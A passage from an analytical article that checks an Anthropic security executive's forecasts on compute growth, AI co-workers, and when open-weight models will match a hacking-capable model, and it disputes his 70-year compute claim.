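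He makes most of his forecasts on stage. In 2024 he spoke on a panel at the DataGrail Summit and at a meeting held by Sierra Ventures, an investment firm. In April 2025 he spoke at the Cloud Security Alliance's summit during RSAC, a large security conference, and later that year he gave his Las Vegas talk. In June 2026 he spoke at the Confidential Computing Summit and at a conference run by Rubrik, a data-security company. SANS (2026) announced that he would give a keynote in August called "An Update from the Scaling Laws Frontier", nearly the same title as his RSAC talk. CyberCon scheduled him to speak in Melbourne on 16 October 2026.

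### Seventy years of fourfold growth

Most of these talks start from the same premise about compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. VentureBeat (2024) reported that Clinton told the DataGrail Summit that training compute had grown fourfold every year for 70 years, since the 1957 perceptron, an early neural network. The abstract of his RSAC talk, Cloud Security Alliance's *An Update from the LLM Scaling Laws Frontier* (2025), opens with the same claim, and he repeated it in Las Vegas. He adds the scaling hypothesis, that models get smarter as developers put more compute into them, and concludes that companies should plan for models trained with four times as much compute in a year and 16 times as much in two.

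The 70-year figure cannot be right. If training compute had grown fourfold every year from 1957 to 2025, it would have increased by a factor of 4^68, or about 10^41. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Dividing that by 10^41 implies that training the perceptron took less than a hundred-trillionth of one operation.

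The real growth was about half as large in orders of magnitude. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the compute used to train 123 milestone systems. It rose from about 3 × 10^4 operations in 1952 to 2 × 10^14 in 2010. From the 1952 figure to Grok 4, compute grew by about 22 orders of magnitude, or roughly a doubling every year.

Estimates for old systems are rough, but their uncertainty is too small to explain the error in Clinton's claim, which is off by about 19 orders of magnitude. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI allows for an error of about 31 times in either direction on its most speculative figures, or one and a half orders of magnitude.

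The growth rate changed around 2010, when deep learning took off:

| Period | Models counted | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | Milestone systems | About 1.5 times |
| 2010–2022 | Milestone systems, without the very largest | About 4.3 times |
| Late 2015–2022 | The very largest systems | About 2.3 times |
| Since 2010 | Notable models | 4.4 times |
| Since 2020 | Frontier language models | About 5 times |

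The first three rows are converted from the doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues found. Their data included only 16 of the very largest systems, and they warned that the slower growth among these might be noise. The fourth row comes from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the fifth from its more recent summary.

So fourfold growth describes the past 15 years well but is a little low for frontier language models. Clinton's planning advice still holds because it depends only on the recent rate. Seventy years of growth at that rate, through periods when AI funding collapsed, would have been a strong reason to expect it to continue, but the rate dates only from around 2010 and could end. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to increased spending, and no company can keep quadrupling its budget.

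Clinton gave a better argument at the end of the Las Vegas talk, where he predicted that the pace would hold for at least two more years, based on what he could see of chips, data-centre construction and new research. This forecast covers a much shorter period and has more direct evidence behind it.

Clinton also sometimes treats compute and ability as the same thing. Sierra Ventures' *Inside Enterprise AI Security* quotes him as saying that by the time a company finishes its AI project, "there will be a 4× more powerful model available in the marketplace". Scaling laws relate compute to a model's errors in predicting text, which fall gradually as compute increases. A model trained with four times the compute is better, but not four times better by any agreed measure.

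His practical conclusion has still held up well. At the DataGrail Summit he warned that companies planning only for chatbots, and not for agents that direct other agents, would fall far behind. Two years later, government agencies were publishing guidance on agents, and many companies considered agents an insider risk. This may be his best forecast, though he gave no number or date that could have proved it wrong.

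### The forecasts with dates

Clinton's other forecasts are easier to check. In Las Vegas, he said Anthropic's August 2025 threat report was three or four weeks old, so the timeframes he gave there start from about September 2025.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Everybody patches software daily | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Missed |
| April 2025 | AI employees with their own accounts start work on company networks | April 2026 | Partly right |
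| September 2025 | The first start-ups sell an AI that joins a team as a co-worker | May to June 2026 | Unclear |
| September 2025 | AI writes "maybe" 98% of Anthropic's code | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| September 2025 | AI co-workers spread through the economy | March 2027 to September 2028 | Not yet due |
| June 2026 | An open-weight model has advanced hacking skills | January to April 2027 | Not yet due |
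| June 2026 | Software stops shipping with security bugs | June 2028 to June 2031 | Not yet due |

**Daily patching.** Clinton told VentureBeat that "a year, maybe two years from now", everybody would go from planning for Patch Tuesday, the monthly day on which Microsoft releases security fixes, to patching every day. He expected AI to make it far easier for attackers to find flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding them. Fortune (2026) reported that Mythos had cut the time defenders have to patch from days to a few hours, and that the Cloud Security Alliance had warned that AI was finding flaws faster than organisations could keep up. Clinton was right about the threat, but he overestimated how quickly companies would adapt, since organisations that couldn't keep up in 2026 had hardly all switched to daily patching by 2025.

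**AI employees.** In April 2025, Clinton told Axios that virtual employees with their own memories, roles, accounts and passwords would begin to appear on corporate networks within a year. Exactly a year later, Wilkins (2026) called the forecast "dead wrong" in *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised*, an article for the technology site Futurism, citing security failures, publicity stunts and a study arguing that agents could never be reliable.

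In his July 2026 essay, however, Clinton wrote that agents of this kind already worked inside Anthropic. The company's incident-response agent, which fits the description fairly closely, was in use by November 2025, five months before his deadline.

Neither man's evidence settles whether the forecast was right. Wilkins shows that agents often work badly, but the forecast was about whether they would be there, and Axios's wording was only that they would "begin". Clinton's evidence comes from his own employer, which builds the agents and has every reason to adopt them early. "Partly right" is a fair verdict until someone counts the other companies where an agent has its own account and a lasting role.

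**AI teammates for sale.** In Las Vegas he was much more specific about what start-ups would offer. The AI would have a name, a Slack account, an email address and a virtual desktop, and would go through the company's onboarding and sit in on team meetings. He expected the first versions to be rough. Use of the label "AI employee" can't confirm this forecast, because companies used such language before he did. Axios noted that Lattice, which makes software for managing staff, said in 2024 that bots should be part of the workforce and have places in the organisation chart, then backed down after complaints. A fair test would need a product with all these features, and no published survey of the market has looked for one.

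Clinton estimated that Claude was writing 80% to 90% of all code at Anthropic, and about 90% of the code in Claude Code, its programming tool. If the share kept rising, he said, it might reach 98% in 18 months, and an engineer would then assign a day's worth of tasks in the morning and check the results in the evening. An industry-wide figure wouldn't test this forecast, because it covers only Anthropic, and in the same talk he estimated that perhaps 1% of the world's programmers had adopted coding agents. A count that included code AI suggested but engineers didn't keep wouldn't test it either.

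He also said that Anthropic could already automate almost all its junior work, in every function from IT to physical security, and was becoming less interested in hiring junior staff. He thought this would send "shock waves through the economy" within 18 to 36 months. He compared IT workers to a medieval blacksmith who hears about horseshoe factories and worries about the quality of the horseshoes, when he should be worrying that people will stop travelling by horse.

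### How Mythos learned to hack

Clinton's forecasts for 2027 depend on his account of how Mythos became so good at hacking. According to Converge Digest, he told the Confidential Computing Summit that Anthropic had used reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming in general, and that its skill at finding and exploiting flaws was an unintended side effect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

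The connection makes sense because an attacker starts with the same work as a programmer fixing a bug. Both have to work out what the code does, as opposed to what its author intended, and find an input that makes it fail. The attacker then looks for a failure they can exploit. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described Mythos as alarming because it might go further, finding five separate flaws in one program and combining them into a single attack.

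Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a similar account in April. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reported that the company became alarmed when Mythos discovered unknown flaws in every major web browser and operating system. Mythos may have gained these abilities by accident, but Clark called it "not a special model" and, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), expected Anthropic's next very large model to have them built in.

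Clinton concluded that if hacking skill comes with programming skill, every developer that builds a strong programming model will get both. The Chinese company Moonshot has since provided something close to a test by removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so most of the improvement remained without the attack material, as Clinton's account would predict.

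### Seven to ten months

In June 2026, Clinton forecast that an open-weight model would have hacking skills like those of Mythos within 7 to 10 months. He expected about 18 hard months to follow, in which attackers could use such models against software that nobody had yet repaired. After that, he predicted, defenders would have a permanent advantage.

He seems to have set this out at two events. Rubrik's *One Frontier* (2026) lists a 15-minute session on 9 June in which he discussed Mythos with Anneka Gupta, Rubrik's chief product officer. The news aggregator Digg carried quotations from him on 13 June, including the 18-month figure. The Confidential Computing Summit was not until 24 June, so the quotations most likely come from the Rubrik session. Rubrik offers a recording to people who register. Its description mentions AI coding models that "accidentally become world-class offensive cyber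 tools", which matches his account of Mythos but doesn't confirm the dates.

The summit is much better documented. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), the organisers' own summary, describes the 7 to 10 months as an "explicitly personal estimate" of how long defenders had left. Clinton's slides, *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure* (2026), include the heading "How we defend for the next 7-10 months". Neither source mentions the 18 months, so that figure is the least well documented.

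Converge Digest also reported the forecast, but elsewhere in the same article it gave the 7 to 10 months as open-weight models' current lag behind the frontier. Counted from Mythos's release in April, a lag of that length would have open-weight models catching up between November 2026 and February 2027, whereas the forecast, made in June, gives January to April 2027. The slides and the organisers' summary both support reading the figure as a forecast.

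Other people gave different dates. In April Alex Stamos, chief product officer at the security company Corridor, told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months", which ran out in October. Anthropic's co-founder Clark gave a longer estimate. Washington Technology quotes him as saying that rival companies would match Mythos in a few months and Chinese open-weight models would follow "a year to a year and a half later", which points to the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Semafor understood him to mean within a year and a half altogether, which would be October 2027. Even on that reading, Clark expected defenders to have up to half a year more than Clinton did.

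Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence so far. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that on 3 December it led the open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Its hacking score was more than double its predecessor's. A single test score doesn't establish that it can find unknown flaws in a browser and chain them as Mythos did, so Clinton's forecast has not yet come true. But Moonshot could evidently have released a model that scored 90.5%, and chose not to. People who download the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in. On this evidence, Clinton's range looks realistic and Clark's looks too long.

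Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject, since open-weight models compete with Claude. In a summer 2026 statement, it acknowledged that some people accused it of wanting to ban such models to protect its business, and said it had never advocated a ban. Clinton's advice at the summit, which didn't depend on a ban, was that defenders should use AI for detection and response, fix flaws faster, and design systems on the assumption that an intruder will get in.

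### A permanent advantage for defenders?

Clinton is optimistic about the third stage because software makers have their products before attackers do. If a maker runs a model like Mythos at every step, from writing the code to testing and release, it can find and fix the flaws before an attacker sees the product. He also says on a slide that "there's only so many ways for software to be wrong" that are useful to an attacker. On this view, defenders can eliminate the exploitable flaws because there are a limited number of them.

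In his abstract for the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), he estimated that this world was two to five years away. The 7 to 10 months and the 18 months add up to a little over two years, ending between July and October 2028. The three-stage version therefore fits only the most optimistic end of his range.

The evidence since June suggests that fixing flaws will take longer than finding them. In Constellation Research's *Claude Mythos and the Future of Enterprise Security* (2026), the analyst Chirag Mehta argued that most organisations already have plenty of findings and are too slow to act on them. Somebody has to confirm that a flaw is real, work out whether an attacker could use it, and write and release a safe fix. Rubrik, for example, scanned its own code with Mythos for a month and found so many possible security issues that it rebuilt its review process, according to SiliconANGLE's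 *A month with Anthropic’s Mythos left Rubrik rethinking remediation* (2026).

Anthropic's experience has been similar. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could fix their software first. When it launched a wider programme for defenders in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

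The difficulties with remediation cast doubt mainly on the 18-month forecast, because companies will still be running today's software in 2028. They don't refute the idea of a permanent advantage, which concerns software that hasn't been released yet. A maker that finds a flaw before release can fix it without asking customers to install anything.

A more basic problem is that the advantage lasts only while defenders have models at least as good as the attackers'. Clinton accepts this, writing in the abstract that if the weights of a Mythos-class model leak, "the advantage inverts overnight", and he proposed confidential computing to protect against this. But he expects open-weight models to reach that level within months, and then attackers won't need a leak. His argument holds only if defenders keep getting access to something better and use it before each release.

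He expects the change to take longer in critical infrastructure and in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power grids and water systems. Anthropic wrote in October that state-sponsored attackers had spent years gaining footholds in such systems, and better software in the next release won't remove attackers who already have access.
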